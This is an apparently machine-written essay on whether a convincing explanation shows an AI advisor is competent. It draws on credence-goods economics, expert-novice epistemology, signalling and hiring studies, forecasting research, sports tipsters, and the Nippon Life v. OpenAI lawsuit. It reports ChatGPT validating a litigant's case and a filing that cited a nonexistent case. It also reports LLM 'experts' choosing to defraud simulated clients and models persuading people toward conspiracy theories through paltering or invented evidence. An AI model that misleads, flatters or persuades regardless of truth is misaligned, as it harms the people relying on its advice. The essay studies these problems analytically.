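# When a convincing explanation is evidence that an AI advisor is competent

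## Advice whose quality the buyer cannot check

People who consult a lawyer, a doctor or a financial advisor usually cannot tell whether the answer is right, but they can judge the explanation that comes with it. They notice its fluency, technical vocabulary, detail, confidence and citations, which together make up the advisor's display of expertise. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now answer the same kinds of question with the same kind of display. Clients therefore need to know when a convincing explanation is evidence that the advice is right, rather than only that the advisor explains things well.

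A lawsuit in a federal court in Illinois began with advice of this kind. Graciela Dela Torre had claimed long-term disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow under her employer's policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer ended the benefits in 2021, she sued, and they settled in January 2024. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) later filed against OpenAI, she gave up all further claims, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", which bars her from bringing it again. A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and omissions and that she wanted to reopen it. He disputed the errors and reminded her of the release and the dismissal.

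She then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT answered yes, according to the complaint as retold in Pierga's *GPT, Esquire* (2026). Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. On 13 February 2025 the court refused to reopen the case, holding that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She started a second suit and filed 44 motions and other requests in it, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. One of her filings cited a case, "Carr v. Gateway, Inc.", that Nippon Life says does not exist.

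Most of this is one side's account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, and the case was still pending when Kalish (2026) wrote *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* in October. But the client's situation is common. Someone without legal training in Dela Torre's position in January 2025 has two advisors with opposite answers and cannot tell from the law which is right. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told Pierga that AI can produce legal argument "in a way that looks convincing, even if it is factually wrong".

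### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. A car has qualities of both kinds, since a buyer can see its colour in the showroom but learns its fuel consumption only after a few tanks. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which are goods or services, such as car repair, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

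A garage's customer can usually tell afterwards whether a repair was sufficient, because the car runs, but not whether it was necessary. Chiu and Karni (2020) restate the original idea this way in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, and add that the person who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair because it is cheaper to do both jobs together. Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that brake shoes replaced too early work just as well as those replaced on time, so a working car does not show that the repair was needed. Bad outcomes can also mislead. A wisdom tooth that was perfectly sound at the last check-up may start to hurt, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist missed anything.

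Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish two meanings of "credence good" in the literature. In the sense they use, the buyer does not know which quality she needs, as with repairs. In the other, she knows what she wants but cannot afford to check that she got it, as with organic food. Advice can be a credence good in both senses. A client may not know whether she needed a lawsuit, and may also be unable to tell whether the argument made in it was sound.

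The main doubt about AI advice is whether it is sound. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) give as examples a fluent answer with fabricated citations, a program that fails only in rare cases, and a wrong medical recommendation that looks persuasive to a layperson. Users who discover the mistake may do so only after they have acted. Zhang and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Biermann and co-authors, whose 2022 experiments found that people can perceive algorithmic advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly.

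Whether a piece of advice is a credence good depends on who receives it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that there may be no credence problem when a patient has a medical education and can judge for himself whether a treatment is necessary. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, an internal medicine resident describes a patient who trusted a chatbot's dramatic recommendation, which was based on one mildly abnormal test result. The doctor could see that the clinical context was missing, so the advice was close to a search good for the doctor, though it was a credence good for the patient.

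Whether a buyer can check advice depends partly on the question. A tip on Saturday's match is an experience good, since the buyer learns by Saturday night whether it was right. The buyer of a pension plan may wait thirty years and still not know how much of the result was luck. A single answer can also combine statements that are easy to check with others that are hard to check. For example, anyone with access to a case database can find out in minutes whether "Carr v. Gateway, Inc." exists, but whether a signed release covers a new claim is a question for a lawyer, and ultimately a judge.

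### Three ways to cheat a car owner

The standard terms for what goes wrong come from repairs. If a broken-down car needs only an engine adjustment and the garage replaces the whole engine, that is overtreatment, which means recommending or supplying a more expensive service than the client needs. The owner gets a working car and does not notice the difference. If the engine is worn out and the garage only adjusts it, that is undertreatment, which means supplying a service that does not solve the client's problem. If the garage adjusts the engine but bills for a new one, that is overcharging, which means billing for a more expensive service than the garage supplied.

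Dulleck and Kerschbamer start from a piece of everyday advice, which is to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot. The part shows that the mechanic really did replace something, so it guards against overcharging. It guards against overtreatment only if the owner can look at the part and tell that it was faulty. (Even the first protection is imperfect: Kerschbamer and Sutter note that a garage could hand over a part from another car.)

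The same three failures occur in advice. A lawyer who recommends a lawsuit when a letter would be enough is overtreating, a doctor who prescribes rest for a heart attack is undertreating, and a consultant who bills ten hours for two hours of work is overcharging. A chatbot with a flat monthly price cannot bill for work it didn't do, but it can still recommend too much or too little. It can do this by mistake, with nothing to gain.

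### Competence, honesty and persuasiveness

All three kinds of cheating require a garage that knows what is wrong with the car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly leave differences in experts' ability out of their model because, they say, such differences are less specific to credence goods. A chatbot's user has to consider these differences, so it helps to have separate words for cheating and lack of ability.

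An advisor's competence is how often its answers are correct on the kind of question asked. Its persuasiveness is how often clients accept those answers, correct or not. Its honesty is whether it tells clients the answer it actually reached. For example, a competent but dishonest mechanic might find a loose belt and tell the customer that the engine is dead.

Each of the three can occur without the others. Competence occurred alone in an experiment by Erlei (2025), *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, in which large language models played the experts in a simulated market for credence goods. The experts were fully competent by design, because each received a free and perfectly accurate diagnosis of every client before choosing a cheap or an expensive treatment. They nevertheless consistently set out to defraud their clients, though less so when Erlei wrote concern for others into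 their objectives. They were not persuasive either. When other language models played the clients and no rule obliged the expert to solve the client's problem, no transaction succeeded, because the experts set aggressive prices and the clients distrusted them.

An advisor can be honest without being competent or persuasive, like a friend who sincerely guesses, guesses badly, and is ignored. An advisor who is only persuasive is an ordinary con artist. Others have some of these qualities but not all, and Dela Torre's lawyer may be one of them. The court ruled as he had advised on reopening the case, but his client had not accepted his answer. A single question cannot establish how competent or persuasive he was, because both are rates measured over many questions.

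The parties in the Illinois case dispute whether the word "honesty" applies to a chatbot. In a filing that Kalish quotes, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent" to induce a breach of contract. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and that the relevant intent is the company's. A client loses about as much from a wrong answer whether the advisor was ignorant or dishonest, but the two causes need very different remedies. An examination can detect ignorance but not dishonesty, and a penalty for lying does not correct an advisor that is sincerely mistaken.

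### How much a convincing explanation is worth

A client has the explanation and wants to know about the answer. The quantity that connects them is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign accompanies correct advice than incorrect advice:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{share of correct answers with a convincing explanation}}{\text{share of incorrect answers with a convincing explanation}}$$

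A ratio of 1 means that the sign is not evidence. The client first estimates the odds that the answer is right without having read the explanation. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the client then multiplies those odds by the ratio to get the odds after reading the explanation.

Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before anyone reads an explanation. Suppose also that 95% of the right answers come with a convincing explanation. How much a convincing explanation raises the odds then depends on how often the wrong answers come with one too. The table compares an advisor that explains its wrong answers convincingly 80% of the time with one that does so 20% of the time.

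| Wrong answers that convince | Likelihood ratio | Right and convincing | Wrong and convincing | Chance that a convincing answer is right | Chance that an unconvincing answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 760 | 160 | 83% | 50% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 760 | 40 | 95% | 20% |

A convincing explanation from the first advisor raises the client's confidence from 80% to about 83%, so it is hardly worth reading. One from the second raises it to 95%, which cuts the risk of error from one in five to one in twenty. Both advisors explain their right answers equally well, so a client who has seen only good explanations of right answers cannot tell which kind of advisor she has. She would also need to know how convincing the advisor's explanations are when it is wrong.

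The last column shows that a bad explanation is strong evidence even with the first advisor, lowering the client's estimate from 80% to 50%. When nearly every answer sounds convincing, the rare unconvincing one is more informative than the rest.

An advisor can therefore become more persuasive and less informative at the same time. If the first advisor learns to make 95% of its wrong answers convincing too, clients will accept 950 answers instead of 920, and the ratio will fall to 1. A convincing answer will then be right 80% of the time, the same as before anyone read the explanation.

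The ratio also depends on the reader. A lawyer who looks up every citation will not find a brief convincing if it rests on a case that does not exist, so fewer wrong briefs convince her than convince her client, and the ratio is higher for her. Percentages for "convincing" therefore mean little unless we know who was judging and what kind of answer they were judging.

### What changes when the advisor is an AI

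A lawyer needs hours and some knowledge of the law to write a ten-page argument, which is one reason such a document could count as evidence of competence. A chatbot can produce ten pages for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The dozens of filings in Dela Torre's second lawsuit came from one person without a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people who represent themselves in court, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

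Training may also matter. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to tune chatbots towards answers that people rate highly. Raters who cannot check the answers may reward whichever reads better.

Illinois requires anyone who practises law to hold a licence from the state's Supreme Court. ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Examination with a score of 297, as Nippon Life acknowledges in its complaint, but it has no licence anywhere in the United States. The score is fairly good evidence of competence. A licence also means that there is a person who can lose the right to practise. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice.

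There are three main views of what a client should make of an AI advisor's explanation. The first is that good reasoning is evidence of competence, because a sound argument is easier to build for a true answer than for a false one. On this view, a competent advisor is much more likely than an incompetent one to give a convincing explanation, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1. Sceptics hold that a convincing explanation is evidence of persuasiveness instead, because advisors that depend on clients accepting their advice learn to sound right whether or not they are. This moves the ratio towards 1. The third view, from the economics of credence goods, is that incentives and liability matter more than the explanation, so a client is better off asking what the advisor stands to lose by being wrong.

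## The view that good reasoning is evidence of competence

The main reason to treat good reasoning as evidence of competence is that someone who does not understand a subject can guess the right answer, but will usually find it hard to explain it, defend it against objections and say how certain it is. The view can allow for some fluent explanations being uninformative, as long as clients can recognise the informative ones.

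### How a novice can compare two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no opinion of her own that she trusts. Dela Torre was in a similar position when her lawyer and ChatGPT gave her opposite answers. The novice can check some of an expert's statements, which Goldman calls exoteric, but many of the important ones are esoteric, meaning she can't check them. She can therefore rarely confirm the argument step by step.

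A novice who can't tell whether two experts' replies are sound can still watch how they handle objections. If one expert has a reply to every piece of evidence her rival offers, and the rival never manages to reply to hers, the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a fallible sign of expertise. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

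Arguments are one of five sources of evidence on his list. The others are agreement from further experts, appraisals by third parties (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Agreement can be worth much less than it seems. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. Let X and Y stand for the facts that two experts, X and Y, each believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is

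$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, he agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the fraction is 1. It is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so when H is false. A client who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another has the same problem, since two models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

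Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites Friedberg and co-authors, who in 1999 compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies.

Track records may be the novice's best source. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right can therefore prove her skill to people who never learn any astronomy. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find such a record and that jurors cannot look one up during a trial, and he calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Only one of his five sources, the arguments, is part of the explanation itself, so even he relies mostly on evidence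 from outside it.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that dialectical superiority identifies people who are familiar with an issue and good at arguing, and that industry lobbyists can be both. In a debate about climate change, he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He argues that agreement is similarly hard for novices to assess, because scientists routinely rely on one another's work and it takes expertise in the field to know when they rely on it too much. Levy concludes that novices can use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust, but not to work out whom to trust from scratch.

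The test still has some use despite his objection. It exposes advisors who know too little about the subject to answer objections, and many human bluffers are like that. But a chatbot that replies fluently to every objection will pass whether or not its answer is right, so the test excludes fewer bad advisors than it used to.

Clients with only one advisor can't watch an exchange between advisors, and they tend to judge the advisor by the answer. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants read claims such as a nurse recommending Valium, or plenty to drink, for a severe cough, and revised their opinion of the source according to how expected the claim was. This is reasonable up to a point. In one of the Bayesian models tested, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable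 one flips a coin. If a client thinks an advisor is 80% likely to be reliable, an answer she already considered 90% likely raises that figure to 88%, but one she considered 10% likely lowers it to 44%, even if the answer is correct. Clients often pay for advice because their own expectations may be wrong, and in those cases this way of judging lowers their trust in the better advisor.

### Why costly analysis can be a signal

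Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling in economics gives another reason to expect good analysis from good advisors, and it doesn't require the client to follow the argument. The client can observe a piece of work even when she can't observe the advisor's competence directly. If the work takes a competent advisor less effort than an incompetent one, there may be an amount of it that only the competent advisor finds worth producing. A client who sees that amount can then infer that the advisor is competent.

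Suppose that being taken for competent is worth 1,000 dollars to an advisor, and that a page of careful analysis costs a competent advisor 50 dollars of effort and an incompetent one 200 dollars. Six pages cost the competent advisor 300 dollars, which is worth paying. They would cost the incompetent advisor 1,200 dollars, which is more than the reputation is worth. Clients can therefore trust anyone who hands over six pages, even if they don't understand a word. (A warranty can work in the same way, because it costs more to an advisor who is often wrong.)

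Suppose AI changes the cost of writing a page to 10 dollars for the competent advisor and 12.50 for the incompetent one. The incompetent advisor can now afford to match anything up to 80 pages, so the competent one has to write 81 to stand out, which costs 810 dollars instead of 300. If a page costs both of them 10 dollars, length can't distinguish them.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses a model of this kind, in which AI saves more effort for people of lower ability. Clients can sometimes still tell more able people from less able ones, but the more able have to produce more to prove themselves, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves. In other cases both groups submit the same work, and clients learn nothing about ability from it.

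### What happened to job applications

Hiring provides evidence on which of these happens. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job. Click records showed how long applicants had spent reading the job post and writing.

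Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote one that fitted the job better, and they were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half, so the text can't have contained much expertise. It was informative because better workers were more willing to make the effort. The website added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months after 26 March 2024.

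| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a better proposal (one standard deviation) | 25.67 dollars | 14.85 dollars |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |
| Link between time spent and score | Positive | Positive without the website's AI tool, negative with it |

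Proposals written with the website's tool scored 11.88 on average, more than twice the old average. Time spent on a proposal still predicted five-star work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer recognise careful freelancers by their writing. The evidence on ratings is limited because only freelancers who were hired could earn one, and the later figures cover 1,659 of them, compared with 8,185 earlier.

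Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so they estimate the effect of losing the signal completely rather than report an observed change in hiring.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the writing tool on the same website, using a different measure of how closely a letter matched the job. Freelancers who had written the least tailored letters improved most. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Because employers could not see who had used the tool, it fell for letters written without the tool too. Employers began to rely more on applicants' work histories, whose correlation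 with replies rose by 22%. This is a shift from the first of Goldman's sources to the last, and it disadvantages newcomers, who have no record. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages over the months they studied.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make a text a better or worse guide to its writer's expertise, depending on whether experts or non-experts gain more from using it. In experiments in 2023, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, some in a field they knew and some in a field they didn't. They wrote each one alone and then again with ChatGPT available. About 800 people with experience of hiring or investing guessed which writers were experts. ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike, and it increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9%, although one of the measures showed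 no clear change. But among writers from countries where English is not a main language, experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately from the texts written with ChatGPT available.

The same experiments give a rough estimate of how strongly a convincing pitch indicated expertise. Evaluators rated the author as more than 60% likely to be an expert for 36% of the pitches by experts and 32% of those by non-experts. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, which raises a 50% chance of expertise to about 54%. Half of these pitches were written without ChatGPT, which suggests that writing was not strong evidence of expertise even before AI. However, the authors were recruited from an online survey platform, and a lawyer's written opinion might reveal more.

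An employer reads a job applicant's letter to judge the applicant, but a client reads an advisor's explanation mainly to judge the answer. When the advisor is a chatbot, the effort of writing is no longer a clue, and only the explanation's content can be informative.

### Forecasters whose reasoning predicted accuracy

Forecasts are a good test of whether an explanation's content is informative, because events eventually show who was right. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, 2020) analysed geopolitical forecasts from an online prediction forum and company earnings forecasts by financial analysts. They found that forecasters whose written justifications contained a higher proportion of uncertain statements tended to be more accurate. They could also identify skilled forecasters and accurate individual predictions from the text alone.

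Karvetski and co-authors reached a compatible result in a 2022 study of forecasting tournaments. The top forecasters did more to weigh conflicting considerations in their rationales. They also made more use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often an event happens. For example, someone forecasting whether a government will fall this year might begin with how often governments of that kind fall in a year.

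These findings support the view, since the explanations contained information about accuracy. But the informative features were different from the ones that usually impress people. People display expertise partly through confidence, yet these accurate forecasters expressed more doubt. Researchers also found the patterns by using statistical tools on large collections of text, and a client with a single explanation may not notice them.

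The features are also easy to imitate. Writing "probably" takes no skill, and a chatbot can add a comparison class to any answer on request. Forecasters in a tournament had little reason to fake either, because the tournament scored only their predictions. If clients began to reward answers that contain hedges and comparison classes, advisors who wanted to be believed would supply them, and the features would lose value as tailored cover letters did. A comparison class that the client can look up would be an exception, because an advisor who invents the numbers risks being caught.

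### Debate before a less informed judge

Goldman's novice learns most from an exchange between opponents, and AI can make such exchanges easy to arrange. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. If so, the model with the true answer should usually win, even before a judge who could not have found that answer alone.

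*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, to a judge who had not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Language model judges chose it 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate.

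This is unusually good evidence for the view, because persuasiveness and truth went together. But the design helped, because the story settled each question and the debaters could quote from it with a tool that confirmed the quotations were real. A debater with the true answer could therefore usually point to a passage that the judge could rely on. There may be no such passage when someone asks whether to sue or how to invest for retirement, and the judge then has to weigh two plausible arguments, as in Levy's climate debates.

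### Whether truth is easier to argue for

Most people who consult a chatbot hear only one side, so it matters whether true claims are more convincing than false ones when no one argues the other side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking in the first three experiments classed 91% of the theories as false.

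The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, it lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theories and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for them. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, produced similar results and argued for the theories just as readily. The fact that the chatbot had shifted a participant's opinion was therefore almost no evidence of which side was right.

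Participants in these two experiments also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment). However, a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found better overall ratings for the side arguing against the theories. The ratings are less consistent than the changes in belief, but they don't suggest that false arguments reliably sound worse.

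In the third experiment, GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theories, but still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against them. This was partly because the model now failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations assigned to that side, and often ended up arguing against it. The truth had an advantage here because the advisor was restricted, not because participants had become better at spotting bad arguments.

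Even accurate statements could mislead. In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, its arguments for the theories still raised belief in them by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 points in the third. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A client who verifies every statement in an explanation may still have been led to a false conclusion.

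The fourth experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially when they argued for the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The value of a convincing argument as evidence therefore depended on which company's model the participant used.

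Some results did favour the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Across the models in the fourth experiment, arguments against the theories also had much more effect on what people said they would post on social media. After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief among people who had heard the case for a theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. This only partly supports the hope behind debate, because the participants were also told that the chatbot had misled them, and a judge in a debate would not be told this.

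The experiments count heavily against the idea that an ordinary reader can recognize false claims. They do not show how often convincing advice is wrong in practice, since most chatbots are not instructed to mislead. Their participants also had not made up their minds beforehand.

### Conditions for the view to hold

A convincing explanation is strong evidence only if something makes it harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. The effort needed to imitate a good explanation can do this, but length and polish now take little effort, so the work has to be of a kind that AI cannot do for the advisor. Vaccari's example is a supervised work trial, which he assumes gives able people a larger advantage than writing does. In his model, however, more capacity for such trials sometimes leaves clients with less information, because it leads the companies selling AI to serve weaker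 candidates instead of stronger ones. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a supervised trial is a test on questions whose answers the examiner already knows, which measures competence without relying on the explanation.

An opponent can also make a wrong answer hard to defend. It has to know the subject and make different mistakes from the advisor, or its agreement will add nothing. It also has to look for faults. A client who asks a second chatbot whether the advice is sound may get a polite endorsement, so it is safer to ask for the best case against the advice and then put that case to the advisor.

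A reader who can check an explanation's steps does not need other evidence that those steps are right. If she can repeat a chatbot's calculation, it does not matter how easily the chatbot produced it. But checking is better at finding errors in an explanation than at finding what it leaves out. Dela Torre could have looked up every case that ChatGPT cited, but she would have needed a lawyer or a good opponent to tell her about a real case it had not mentioned.

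## The view that convincing advice shows only skill at persuading: the record of tipsters

Sceptics argue that people who can't judge an answer reward advisors who look competent, whether that look comes from skill or from practice at looking skilled. For example, sounding certain takes a tipster no extra effort, and one who says the home team can't lose on Saturday may well attract more customers than a rival who puts the chance at 60%. If clients choose this way, the persuasive advisors stay in business, and a convincing explanation shows only why they still have clients.

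Tipsters, who publish or sell predictions for others to bet or invest on, are a good test of this view. Their results arrive within days or weeks, and anyone can count them. Their customers are also better placed than patients or litigants to notice that they chose a bad advisor. If people choose advisors badly even here, they are unlikely to do better where the results are hidden.

### What a careful client would pay a charlatan

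Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, give part of the sceptics' argument a mathematical form. A charlatan in their model is someone who knows that he lacks a skill and offers the service anyway. Clients can't observe the skill itself, but they see a signal, such as an exam grade or the result of an apprenticeship. The signal is 1 for a skilled advisor and 0 for a charlatan, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If there are *n* charlatans for every skilled advisor, a client who sees a signal η should conclude that

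$$P(\text{skilled} \mid \eta) = \frac{L}{L + n}, \qquad L = \exp\left(\frac{2\eta - 1}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where L is the likelihood ratio. Suppose there are nine charlatans for every skilled advisor, and an advisor shows a signal of 1, the average for skilled people. With little noise (σ = 0.5), the ratio is 7.4 and the chance that he is skilled is 45%. With a lot of noise (σ = 2), the ratio is 1.13 and the chance is 11%, barely more than the 10% the client would have assumed without looking.

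Clients in the model know how noisy the signal is and pay accordingly. Someone who would give 1,000 dollars for the real service will pay the second advisor 112 dollars at most. Charlatans survive in every equilibrium, but on average clients get what they pay for, and it is the skilled advisors who bear the cost, through lower fees. Berk and van Binsbergen even conclude that exposing the charlatans would harm clients as a group if the skill is scarce enough, because the few skilled advisors would face less competition and raise their prices. (In the basic version a charlatan's service is merely worthless. A bad tip can be worse than that.)

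The sceptics must also claim that advisors can manufacture the display and that clients fail to discount it. Charlatans in the model can't manufacture it, since their signals are lower on average. If they could match skilled advisors exactly, L would be 1 for every signal and the fee for advice would fall to zero. But people do pay tipsters, so either the display carries some information or clients fail to discount it.

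Official records may not help clients much either. Berk and van Binsbergen suspect that finance has many more charlatans than medicine, because training in finance is far shorter and more candidates fail its exams. Yet 7% of American financial advisors and 6% of doctors have a settlement or conviction for misconduct or malpractice on their record. They call their evidence on this circumstantial, and a surgeon who takes on difficult operations may receive complaints without being a charlatan.

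### Tipsters against random picks

*Forecasting sport* (Forrest and Simmons, 2000) studied newspaper tipsters who predicted English football results. According to a summary by the researcher Graham Kendall, such tipsters can often beat random selection, but a reader could do at least as well by always picking the home team. The tipsters also made poor use of public information, according to *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* (Brown and Reade, 2018). *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters* (Amor and Griffiths, 2003) repeated the exercise with five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne. Most passed simple tests of performance, but only two seemed to know anything relevant that was not already public.

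In a larger study, *Betting on Australian Rules Football*, Riley, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 3,442 predictions by 14 journalists and editors over six seasons and 1,141 matches. To measure profit as well as accuracy, they placed an imaginary 2-dollar bet on each prediction and on random picks made by a spreadsheet. The tipsters were right 65% of the time and the spreadsheet 49%. But the tipsters lost about 13 cents per bet and the spreadsheet about 20 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Only one of the 14 finished ahead, by 3.10 dollars after 156 bets. The tipsters' predictions did not improve with experience.

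Riley and colleagues conclude that it is a cognitive distortion to believe that knowledge of the sport improves betting results. That conclusion is slightly stronger than their data support. The 95% confidence interval for the tipsters' advantage runs from minus 5 cents to plus 18 cents per bet, so the tipsters may have had a real advantage that the study was too small to confirm. But even an extra 18 cents per bet would not have turned the spreadsheet's loss into a profit.

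Some studies find that experts have no advantage of any kind. Khazaal, Chatton and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of expertise on football betting*, asked experts and non-experts to predict ten matches of a European Championship. The experts were no more accurate than the non-experts, and none got more than seven right, though ten matches is a very small sample.

### How a tipster can beat chance and still lose to the odds

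A tipster can be right about most matches and still lose money, because bookmakers pay less for likely results. Suppose the home team has a 70% chance of winning and the away team 30%, with no draws. A bookmaker who knows this and wants to keep 7 cents of every dollar bet will offer odds of about 1.33 on the home team and 3.10 on the away team, so a winning one-dollar bet returns $1.33 or $3.10. A tipster who always picks favourites like this one is right 70% of the time and gets back 0.70 × 1.33, or about 93 cents per dollar. Someone who picks by tossing a coin is right only half the time but also gets back about 93 cents per dollar, because winning bets on outsiders return more than twice as much.

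At odds of 1.33, a tipster's picks have to win more than 75% of the time to make a profit, so the tipster has to know something the bookmaker has not already allowed for. The Australian tipsters mostly picked favourites, and won 41% less per correct pick than the spreadsheet.

This also limits how useful a good explanation can be. A tipster may correctly point out that the home team has won its last six matches and that the visitors' best defender is injured. Both facts make a home win more likely, but if the odds already reflect them, they don't make the bet any better. The tipster is competent at judging who will win, but may be no help in deciding whether to bet, which is what his customer needs to know. A customer can therefore confirm every statement in the tip and still make a bad bet.

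Bookmakers' forecasts are hard to beat. *Odd-setters as forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) compared bookmakers' odds with a statistical model on nearly 10,000 English matches, and the model could not outperform the odds. The odds also became more accurate over five years, as growing competition probably made mistakes more expensive for bookmakers.

Tipsters sometimes know things that the odds leave out. Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, studied three seasons of German league football. According to Brown and Reade's summary, the betting market alone picked the right result 53.7% of the time, and combining it with several tipsters' predictions raised that to 56.5%. Bets on the combined forecasts still lost about 9%, because the bookmaker's large margin outweighed the value of the tipsters' knowledge.

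### Nine Norwegian experts and their critic

The Norwegian gambling company Norsk Tipping ran a contest in which media experts published betting coupons. A coupon covers one to ten matches and pays only if every prediction is right. In *Tipping på odds*, Steinkopf, Utvåg and colleagues (2011) compared 568 coupons from nine outlets over two years with a computer's random picks for the same matches. The experts won with 108 coupons and the computer with 53. Both got back 0.67 kroner for every krone staked.

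The reason is the same as in Australia. About 74% of the experts' picks had odds below the overall median of 1.90, compared with 27% of the computer's. The losses were larger because combining matches multiplies the bookmaker's margin. If a bet on a single match returns 87% on average, a coupon with three matches returns 0.87³, or about 66%, and these coupons averaged almost three matches. Only the expert from the newspaper *Dagbladet* made a profit, which came from one coupon at odds of 36.

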